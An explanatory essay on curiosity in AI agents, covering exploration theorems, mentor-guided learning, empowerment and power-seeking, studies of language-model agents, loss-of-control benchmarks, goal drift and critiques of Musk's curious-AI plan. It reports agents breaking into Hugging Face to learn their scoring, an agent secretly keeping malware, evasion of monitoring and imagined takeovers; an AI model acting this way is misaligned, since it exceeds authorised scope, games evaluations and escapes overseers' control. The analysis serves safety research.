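The theorem shows that the agent's destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible. Calling the agent "incapacitated" in the second case is an interpretation. Cohen and colleagues defend it by noting that staff at mental hospitals know people can harm themselves even with a pen, so an agent that can't destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ordinary ability. They accept that this isn't true of a chess program, and that destruction might become inaccessible for obscure reasons other than real incapacity. The theorem doesn't rule out a capable agent in a well-protected place, though it is hard to see how a place could protect the agent from every plan it might try.

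The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent lasts before it destroys itself, so the agent could first work safely for longer than anyone needs it.

A more important limit is that the theorem applies only to agents with the guarantee. No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the strong version doesn't apply to any program a computer could run. The reasoning still matters for programs with a guarantee for a smaller set of environments, if that set includes imaginary ones like the lever's second environment. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always get back to any state, in which case no mistake is permanent.

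AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, so it may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their result. The agent that gives up on the right button may lose half of its possible reward, but it doesn't have to keep trying every lever forever. But lacking the guarantee doesn't make an agent safe. The information-seeking agents that died by sliding into lava in Mantiuk and colleagues' experiments also lacked it.

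The theorem also doesn't directly cover an agent that wants only information. The proof relies on the possibility that one more pull might bring perfect rewards forever, which can happen when rewards come from the environment. An information-seeking agent's reward comes from changes in its own beliefs, and the total is finite if its initial uncertainty is finite. Whether such an agent would survive depends on what it already believes about danger.

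### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should give up on asymptotic optimality in dangerous environments and look for a weaker guarantee. They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it has enough to learn, it lets a mentor, such as a person, choose its actions. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does.

Mentee's chance of asking for help depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by following the mentor for various numbers of steps. The researchers proved that this chance falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Like Inq's guarantee, the proof relies on there being a finite amount to learn. Mentee may also surpass the mentor, which a pure imitator could not do.

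The test was a grid of 10 by 10 squares in which each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on only 6.7% of steps.

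This is a fair demonstration of the idea, but the mentor knew where the dangers were, and a human mentor might not. Mentee could also enter a trap while trying to earn reward, if it has drawn the wrong conclusions from what it has seen. The safety guarantee therefore covers only its exploration, and even this depends on choosing a trustworthy mentor.

They considered an alternative in which a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. They think this would be better if the person could recognise every danger in time. But some dangerous plans may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would neither recognise the danger nor ever carry them out. Mentee has some protection against these plans because it explores only by doing what the mentor does.

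Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents keep a child's surroundings safe enough that most mistakes cause reversible harm, such as a broken arm rather than a broken neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

### Would an ideal agent seek power?

An agent might also survive by gaining control over its surroundings. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that agents like AIXI do this as part of becoming optimal, and that curiosity alone could make an agent seek power. They start from Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023. Instead of searching through every possible future, Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour and improves on it. Hayashi and Takahashi write its choice of action as maximizing

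Q(a) − λ × ln [π*(a) / ζ(a)]

Q(a) is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a and then behaves as it predicts it will. ζ(a) is the agent's predicted probability of taking a, π*(a) is the probability of a under the optimal policy, and λ is the weight on the second term. The original Self-AIXI has no second term, which is equivalent to λ = 0.

Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment, the influence an agent could have over its later observations. By Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation,

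variational empowerment = empowerment − gap between π* and ζ

where the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the steps ahead. As the agent learns, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy and the gap closes. Its variational empowerment therefore rises, and from this they conclude that universal agents maximize empowerment and so tend to seek power.

The equation follows from Hayashi and Takahashi's definitions, but one of those definitions is questionable. Empowerment depends on how well someone could infer the agent's actions from their results. Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probability that the optimal policy takes those actions, given what happened before each one, but choosing an action is different from inferring it from its result.

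Even if we accept the equation, closing the gap doesn't give the agent more control. Suppose an agent stands beside a light switch, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the gap is 0.4 bits, its variational empowerment, which is an estimate of its empowerment, is 0.6 bits. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate by raising it to 1 bit, but the switch still has only two positions. To show that the agent seeks power, one would have to show that it moves to places where its empowerment is larger.

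Hayashi and Takahashi support that step with an example in which an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one offering many actions and the other few. By definition, an agent that wants empowerment prefers the region with more actions, but the example doesn't show that AIXI or a curious agent wants empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual, and their paper contains no experiments.

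They add that the same concerns apply to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. They don't prove this, and their warning relies on treating curiosity and the desire for control as much the same thing. A simpler argument uses Orseau and colleagues' information-seeking agent, which avoids traps because surviving helps it learn, even though nobody rewards it for surviving. It might seek laboratories, computers or electricity for the same reason.

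A curious agent would want such things only while they helped it learn. Suppose a locked room contains ten sealed notes, each worth 1 bit of information. An information-seeking agent wants the key to the room until it has read the notes, while an agent that wants empowerment has a reason to keep the key as long as it opens the door. But an information-seeking agent that considers every computable environment possible may take a very long time to run out of things to learn.

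## Are language-model agents curious, and does curiosity take them beyond their task?

Unlike an ideal information-seeking agent, an agent built on a language model usually has no formula for deciding what to investigate. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an agent, some of the text the model writes is commands. A program runs them and adds the results to the model's input. Such an agent may open files, search the web and run experiments for hours, even though nobody has given it a curiosity reward.

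### Sampling or curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, by Alfonso Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues, argues that current language-model agents explore by chance. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next token. The usual ways of making an agent explore change only how it uses these probabilities to pick tokens or what text it reads. For example, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and a search tool adds documents to the text. The paper argues that neither makes the agent better at predicting its surroundings.

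They would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that meet four conditions, and add a fifth for agents that have to find their own questions. One condition involves the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. The table lists the conditions and the tests they propose for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

| Condition | What the agent has to do | Behavioural test |
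|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve these predictions during the task because of what it observes | See whether its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that didn't get the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Offer actions that are about equally useful for the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, and lose this preference when researchers switch off the curiosity signal |
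| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations leave the context window | Clear the context. The predictions should stay accurate if the agent keeps its stored knowledge, but not if researchers erase that too |
| Choose what to investigate | Come up with its own questions | None proposed |

Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples generates hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, runs the most informative one, and uses the result to choose the next. Suppose it has two equally likely explanations for the material's strength. An experiment that should come out the same way under both provides 0 bits of information, while one that should come out in opposite ways provides 1 bit. The curious agent runs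 the second experiment, while the sampling agent may run either.

The tests are useful because they separate abilities that usually appear together. However, Amayuelas and colleagues say that if a system's workings are hidden and nobody has tested it, we should conclude only that its curiosity "has not been demonstrated". Much of what a large language model computes is hidden in this sense. Their claim that today's agents explore by chance is therefore stronger than their own standard supports.

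### Learning without changing the weights

The main objection to their argument is that a language model can learn from the text in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. Coin C from the earlier examples shows heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. After reading that one flip came up heads, a model could raise its probability of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to 0.82, as Bayes' rule requires. The observation would improve the model's predictions without changing any of its weights.

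Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can satisfy the conditions about predicting and updating. But they argue that an ordinary agent still doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it has learned when the observations leave the context window. They add that different prompts or sampling methods can't fix either problem.

This last claim seems too strong. A prompt could tell the agent to write down several hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show and run the most informative one, and the agent could keep its conclusions in a file. Amayuelas and colleagues accept written hypotheses as the predictive part of a system, and their example of a system that meets the first four conditions never changes its language model's weights. The important question is therefore whether the agent's choices depend on what it expects to learn,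 not whether its weights change.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) studies whether in-context learning can provide a curiosity reward. The researchers trained a neural network to predict what happens in many environments of the same kind, then froze its weights. A separate policy learned to choose actions, using rewards calculated from the frozen network's predictions. This avoids the heavy computation of retraining a world model after every observation to measure learning progress.

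Their new reward measures how much one observation helps to predict all the later ones:

curiosity reward = surprise at later observations without this one − surprise with it

For the first flip of coin C, this reward averages 0.320 bits if one more flip follows and 0.411 bits if two more follow. It approaches the expected information gain, 0.531 bits, as the number of later flips grows. Learning progress for the same flip is 0.714 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that, on average, the information gain always lies between these two rewards if each result depends only on the action and some fixed unknown facts. This condition holds for coin flips and many laboratory experiments.

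The result doesn't extend to environments where one situation leads to the next. They proved that in these environments, no reward calculated from a limited number of the network's predictions can match the expected information gain in every case. Suppose an agent is crossing ice and already knows exactly how slippery it is. Seeing its current position still helps it predict its next one, so it earns a reward even though it has nothing left to learn about the ice. An inexact reward may still be useful, since prediction error is also inexact and an agent using it got through the Doom maze.

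Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards only in settings where their positive result applies. In one, the policy chose points at which to measure an unknown function, and some areas gave much noisier measurements than others. A policy rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas, and its estimate of the function got worse during training even as its reward rose. The new reward and the learning-progress reward both worked about as well as rewarding accurate estimates directly.

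The other two settings were the code-breaking game Mastermind and a puzzle about how potions change stones. Rewarding surprise worked well in both until the researchers made some of the responses random. It then did worse than choosing actions at random, while the other two rewards still worked.

So in-context learning can guide a curious agent, at least when actions don't affect what later actions will do. But the predictors were small networks trained for each setting, and the policies were trained to be curious, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary agent uses its in-context learning to decide what to investigate. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that the probabilities of large language models are often poorly calibrated.

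### Agents that ignore the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents look into something useful when they come across it, by putting complete solutions where agents would find them. For tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For tasks from AppWorld, in which agents manage things like email and calendars, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

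The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, which attempted each task ten times.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution or its listing | Attempts in which it used or opened it | Success without a planted solution | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
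| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Other models had the same problem. The AppWorld command appeared in every GLM-4.7 attempt, but the model used it in only 0.3% of them.

To check whether the agents ignored solutions because they suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found no case of suspicion. With gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution in 96.8% of these attempts. The file's name made little difference, even when it was an instruction to read the file first. But written reasoning may omit some of what influences a model, so reading it can't completely rule out a trained reluctance to use answer keys.

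The agents could use the solutions. They opened or ran the file in 37.1% of Terminal-Bench attempts. That share rose to 53.3% when a message asked them to consider whether anything they had just seen might be relevant, and to 95% when the instructions told them to run the file.

More reasoning also increased how often the agent used the file, from 11.1% of attempts with little reasoning to 37.1% with a lot. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had almost no effect, which fits the view that random variation is no substitute for curiosity.

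Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them solve more SWE-Bench tasks but look at the solution less often. With one agent program, the rate at which they looked fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing without looking around first. Training can have a similar effect. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks did better on its first attempt at AppWorld than one trained on a broader range of tasks, but it used the planted command less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Three attempts to train models to pay more attention to what they found all failed.

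Curiosity and success increased together in one comparison. On Terminal-Bench, the agent used planted solutions most often when told to investigate every file it found. The same instruction raised its success on the original tasks from 40.0% to 44.5%.

Amayuelas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents don't learn from what they observe, but Engländer and colleagues didn't measure the agents' predictions. Ignoring the file is at least as much a failure to pursue the task as a failure of curiosity, because an agent that cared only about finishing the task would have had an excellent reason to open it. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the exact percentages may no longer apply.

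### Building curiosity around a language model

Another approach is to add a curiosity reward. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Amayuelas and colleagues count as meeting the first four conditions. One language model predicts what will happen next in a text-based game, using a list of written hypotheses. Another proposes changes to the list, and the system tends to keep changes that make recent events more predictable. A small neural network plays the game and earns a curiosity reward. The hypotheses carry what the system has learned from one round to the next.

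The game contains water, seeds and animals. Pouring water on a seed grows a plant, a small herbivore needs one plant to grow, and a big herbivore needs two. Levy and colleagues compared three curiosity rewards with random play, in eight runs of 400 rounds each. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect predictions throughout, and 0 means predictions no better than those the language model made without any hypotheses.

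| What the player earned a reward for | Moving onto an object | Growing a plant | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Change in error on each event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Change in error, averaged over types of event | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Rewarding progress on single events did worse than random play at everything except predicting simple movement. The player spent most of its time moving, so the hypotheses explained only movement. Levy and colleagues say progress measured on single events is often noisy. Their formula also treated a rise in error the same as a fall, so random changes could earn a reward. Averaging over six types of event helped, but they had to define the types by hand.

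Prediction error had an unusual advantage in this game. Complicated events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the reward led the player to exactly the events it needed to study. Levy and colleagues don't expect this in more complex environments. The result shows that a poorly measured progress reward can be worse than a crude error reward, but not that error is generally the better choice.

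The system's hypotheses were also fragile, and no longer helped it predict how things grow when the researchers reworded the game's descriptions. Many contained particular examples rather than general rules. The part that explored was a small network, so the experiment shows curiosity in a system that contains language models, not in a language model itself.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model choose what to investigate in a scientific dataset. The model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. The system measures the model's belief by prompting it several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. Suppose the model answers yes eight times out of ten before seeing the result and once out of ten after. The formula starts with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so the initial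 belief is 9/12, or 75%. The later belief counts all 20 answers and is 10/22, or 45%. Because the belief has crossed 50%, the hypothesis counts as a surprise. A search method then favours lines of inquiry that have produced surprises, while still trying others.

This method found 5–29% more surprises than other ways of searching when tested on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. In a separate study on four datasets, 67% of the findings it selected surprised people with advanced degrees in science or technology. When Agarwal and colleagues instead prompted the model to label each hypothesis as surprising or not, and used that label as the reward, the figure was 11%. But people rated the findings about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had selected them.

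A search for surprises may also favour flukes. If all 500 hypotheses were false and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly supporting one, about 25 would still look true, and these would be among the most surprising. Agarwal and colleagues had people check a sample of experiments and found that about 98% correctly carried out the intended test, but a correct test can still produce a fluke. Human researchers face the same danger, and can check for flukes by repeating an experiment on new data.

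Amayuelas and colleagues consider AutoDiscovery the closest of their examples to an agent that chooses its own questions, although people still choose the datasets. Its discoveries stay in the search record and don't change the language model.

A curiosity bonus can also be part of a language model's training. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases one on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the text it wrote. An answer has a perplexity of 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and a perplexity of 8, with a larger bonus, if every token had a probability of 1/8. Amayuelas and colleagues object that this rewards the model for unusual answers rather than for learning about its surroundings. Two answers could say the same thing in different words and earn different bonuses. Unusual answers may well help a model find better solutions during training,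 as Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge, but training a model this way doesn't make it curious about the world.

### Measuring curiosity as a risk

Agents that often ignore useful information may still be too curious, because an agent can overlook a file that would help and open one that it has no permission to read. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, define curiosity as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. They treat it as one of five "misaligned motives". The others are self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).

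The curiosity score is the average of two measures. The first is how often a model asks a clarifying question when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second is how often it chooses to explore something unknown in 150 multiple-choice items where exploring reduces safety.

The first test doesn't fit the definition. A model that asks which of two files a user means is trying to do its task properly and has stayed within its scope. Suppose one model asks for clarification 80% of the time and never explores when it is risky, while another never asks and explores despite the risk 80% of the time. Both score 0.40, although only the second model's behavior is worrying.

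Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models generally scored lower on curiosity than on sycophancy and bias in favour of AI, where many scored around 0.50 or higher. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored no more than 0.3 on curiosity. In three larger Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning raised the average of the five motive scores by 18–33%. Bias in favour of AI was affected most, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning makes models more curious.

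The researchers combine their measurements into a single score:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

Each factor is an average of several scores between 0 and 1. Across the 13 models, the combined score ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. It correlated at 0.84 with how often the models did something dangerous without being caught in 400 simulated cases. This is good evidence for the combined score but weak evidence about curiosity, which makes up only a fifth of one factor. For instance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evading monitoring.

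Curiosity is the supposed motive in 5 of the 20 scenarios behind these cases. In one, an agent has to analyse malicious software and then delete it, but secretly keeps a copy. Huang and colleagues describe this as curiosity overriding the agent's instructions. In the example they show, however, the instructions told the agent to save a hidden copy, so obedience explains its behaviour just as well as curiosity does.

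They also trained Qwen3.5-27B to behave better. Training against its three highest-scoring motives reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Training against all five motives, which added curiosity and power-seeking, also brought the rate to 25%. The model's average on general ability tests fell from 86.2 to 85.7 after the narrower training and to 83.5 after the broader training.

### Drift and information for a purpose

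Agents can also leave their task without looking for anything new. Arike and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), define goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from its normal behaviour when it meets competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a step towards its own. All the agents they tested drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to change goals. This seems to be partly because agents become more likely to continue patterns in their context as it grows.

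Newer agents are better at keeping to their goal under pressure, but they can still drift when they take over from agents that already have. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximize profits for a hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent models generally kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from weaker agents that had drifted from it, they often continued in the same direction.

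This resembles the earlier example of an agent that keeps restating its question and slowly moves away from it. In both cases, the agent treats a record of recent work as a guide to what it should be doing. Its behaviour can change a lot without any attraction to novelty or learning, so goal drift alone isn't evidence of curiosity, and reducing an agent's curiosity wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Repeating the original goal whenever one agent takes over from another might help more, though neither study showed this.

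Agents may also go far beyond their task to get information they can use. In July 2026, agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were being scored.

Seeking information for some further purpose is not evidence of a curiosity drive. A person who needs medicine has a reason to find out whether the pharmacy is open. Similarly, an agent that expects a higher score if it knows the scoring rules has a reason to look for them, even if β is zero.

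To find out whether an agent seeks its scoring rules out of curiosity or to raise its score, researchers could adapt the test for acting to learn by offering the agent the rules once its score is final and nothing it learns can affect a later one. An agent that sought the rules only to raise its score should then ignore them, while a curious agent might still look. If the agent was after a higher score, reducing its curiosity would not stop it from seeking the rules, and its designers would have to change what the score rewards or make the rules harder to reach.

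## Would a maximally curious AI be safe for people?

Some researchers measure curiosity as a risk in AI systems, but Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has proposed it as a way to keep people safe. Musk expects someone to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would want humanity to continue, because humanity is one of the most interesting things in it.

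### Musk's case

In the original version of his argument, from July 2023, Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI would be "pro-humanity" because a universe with people is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to choose whose morality. He also called it the best idea he could think of, and said he would pause work on superintelligence if that were realistic. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

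Musk also worried that an AI taught morality might flip and do the opposite of what it had learned was good. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's opposite in Nintendo's Mario games. Alexander sees little evidence for it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and in his experience it simply refused to praise them. If such flips did happen, a curious AI could presumably flip too, and come to prefer boring things like moon dust to interesting things like cities.

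In a January 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024), Musk also called curiosity his religion, "for the lack of a better word". In a November 2025 interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by Singju Post (2025), he named it as one of three values for AI. Soap Central's *Elon Musk lists the "three most important" things for AI* quotes him as choosing "truth and beauty and curiosity" and warning that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could be dangerous.

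By 2026, Musk was saying that people would be unable to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves and could only try to give it the right values. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to find out where humanity will go, and so would want humanity to keep expanding. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes long passages from the interview.

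Musk made a similar case to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in October 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the interview, he expects a curious AI to value human civilisation as an example of evolution, and to find a species living on several planets far more informative than a dead universe. But he also expects it to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting boundaries and otherwise leaving them alone, which is a weaker assurance than his 2023 description of such an AI as "pro-humanity".

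The proposal has attractions. It doesn't require people to agree about morality or to stay in control. It also gives the AI its own reason to be careful with us, because an agent that wants information would lose some by destroying what it hasn't yet studied.

### More interesting than what?

Musk compares people with rocks and empty planets, but a superintelligence would compare them with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy. Suppose it would learn 100 new things from watching Earth for a year, 1 from watching Mars, and 500 from turning Earth into laboratories and telescopes. In this invented example, people are a hundred times as interesting as Mars and still lose their planet. Mowshowitz likewise objects that Musk considers only trivial alternatives. When Musk told Patel that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same, Mowshowitz replied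 that an AI that cared about this could make its robots different from one another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise Musk's truth-seeking version of the plan in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence. They argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are an inefficient way to pursue and produce truths. This seems right if the AI's reason for keeping people is the discoveries they make. People sleep for a third of their lives, most never do research, and the AI is assumed to be much better at it.

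The argument is less decisive if the AI is studying people. Human history keeps producing new things, so the amount to learn about people isn't fixed, unlike the one bit in the biased coin. Musk's argument is strongest in this form: if the only way to find out what people will do in the next century is to let them live through it, a curious AI has a reason to let them.

However, the AI might not need real people. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, most of them crude. The people in the game SimCity are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic, and a model that crude may answer most of the AI's questions. The AI might also become interested in something else. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Alexander suspects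 that even if human flourishing held an AI's attention for a thousand years, the AI might then find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

So a maximally curious AI that found people interesting would have reason to preserve them only while it learned more from them alive than it could by using the resources they need for something else. If it could gather energy and build laboratories elsewhere, it would have less need for our resources, but curiosity alone would give it no reason to leave them to us.

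### Whose sense of novelty?

How interesting the AI finds people also depends on what it counts as new. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) discusses the human version of this and ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. People don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, although both are endlessly repetitive, but they do want to get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the colour of the pixels changes slightly each time. According to Yudkowsky, people want a steady supply of novelty at a middle level, where they can learn something their earlier insights don't cover.

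A mind could draw these lines elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would be satisfied by the slightly different pixels, and whose lives would look hopelessly repetitive to us. He also imagines aliens who get bored more easily than we do, and who might look at one day in one person's life and ignore the rest of humanity as more of the same.

An AI like the second group of aliens could be as curious as Musk wants and still lose interest in humanity after meeting one person. It might also be curious about the wrong things about people. Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about people turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few simple facts about taste. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

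In a comment on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that Yudkowsky had described human boredom correctly. Hanson wrote that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want new things mainly as signs of status. If he is right, people don't share one sense of novelty, which would make it harder to say which one an AI should have.

### Kept alive, but how?

Even if the AI decided to keep us, it would be curious about what happens to people, which is different from wanting things to go well for them. Musk himself illustrates the difference. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he would still want to be there to see it if AI turned out badly for people.

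Alexander points out that many researchers find fruit flies fascinating, but the flies rarely benefit from this. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. Or it might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

The control group follows from ordinary scientific method. Suppose the AI wants to know whether loneliness shortens people's lives. Lonely people differ from others in many ways, such as their health and income, so the AI may never be able to separate the causes just by watching. It could find the answer by isolating people chosen at random and comparing them with a group it left alone. Human researchers refrain from that experiment because they care about the people in it or because somebody would stop them. An AI that valued only curiosity would have neither reason if nobody could stop it.

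This is a problem for Musk's comparison with a nature reserve. People created reserves for chimpanzees largely because some of them cared about chimpanzees or about nature. Others, curious about disease, kept chimpanzees in cages and infected them with viruses. Curiosity is compatible with both treatments, so the reserve is better evidence for the value of sympathy than of curiosity.

The AI might also preserve us in a form that does us no good. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that valued people as historical relics could keep their brains in amber or store a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. They think a superintelligence would more likely kill everyone, but they can't rule these outcomes out.

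### Getting the intended curiosity into the machine

Everything so far assumes that xAI could make an AI curious in the way Musk intends. Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to do this. Developers train an AI by rewarding some of its behaviour and penalising the rest, and many different goals would lead to the same rewarded behaviour. An AI might pass every test of curiosity, exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, because its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach that goal more easily by destroying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate.

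For example, suppose a machine shakes a tray of ten coins every minute. One AI wants to learn new facts about the coins, and another wants to always know which way up they all are. During training they can only look, so both look after every shake and appear equally curious. Later, somebody leaves a tube of glue beside the tray. The first AI ignores it, while the second glues the coins down so that it never needs to look again. Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to Musk's question about where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

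Alexander gave two more examples. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might stop people from having children, who would make the world more complicated. An AI that measured interest by complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex. Alexander called this an exaggerated scenario, but guessed that most formal definitions of curiosity would have some boring thing that satisfies them too well. Simple agents had already partly confirmed this by settling in front of televisions showing static. Rewarding information gain avoids that trap, so a better formula can help, but this doesn't show that any formula matches what people find interesting.

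Yudkowsky and Soares say that Musk's plan has already misfired for this reason. After xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. By their account, Musk complained that Grok had been too eager to please, and that changing the instructions didn't fix the problem because it lay deeper in the model. The incident is good evidence that xAI could not reliably predict what an instruction would do. It is less informative about curiosity, because xAI asked for frankness and did so with an instruction placed before a user's message, which is a much weaker tool than training.

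Alexander acknowledges that every AI company has this problem, but thinks aiming for curiosity makes it worse. An AI that follows orders is already useful for office work, so developers can watch it do millions of ordinary tasks and learn from their mistakes. A curious AI might be less useful, which would give them less practice before the stakes were high. Developers might also hope to get help with safety research from a slightly superhuman AI, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

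### Would a capable AI value curiosity at all?

Some people hope that nobody will need to train an AI to be curious, because anything intelligent enough to learn about the world must enjoy learning. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares argues that this hope confuses three things that go by the same name:

- curiosity as something people value for its own sake, as part of a good life
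- curiosity as a drive, which evolution gave people because it made them behave usefully
- curiosity as useful behaviour, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense

A capable AI will almost certainly need to behave curiously, but according to Soares, it doesn't follow that the AI will have a drive to do so, still less that it will value curiosity for its own sake. He compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were crushed.

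To protect people even as much as Musk hopes, a curious AI would have to value understanding for its own sake. If it investigates only because knowledge helps with some other goal, like the agent that tried an unknown option once to find out whether it gave a reward, it has no use for people once it has learned whatever about them is relevant to that goal.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could explore its surroundings without needing to enjoy it. One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of information that turns out to matter for unforeseeable reasons, as when a curious person digs at an odd patch of soil for no good reason and finds buried treasure. They reply that a machine could notice that such things sometimes happen and set aside some effort for them. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate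 odd patches of soil only when digging takes little effort. It would have no reason to give itself a feeling of delight as well, just as people open car doors without wishing for a pill that makes them love doing it.

Such a machine would also stop exploring once exploration no longer helped it reach its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then use all the other galaxies to make the best one over and over. A person would find this unbearably dull, but the machine would not be making a mistake. Exploration can last a long time in a rich world, so the machine might seem curious for ages, but it would use only a billionth of its galaxies to find anything out.

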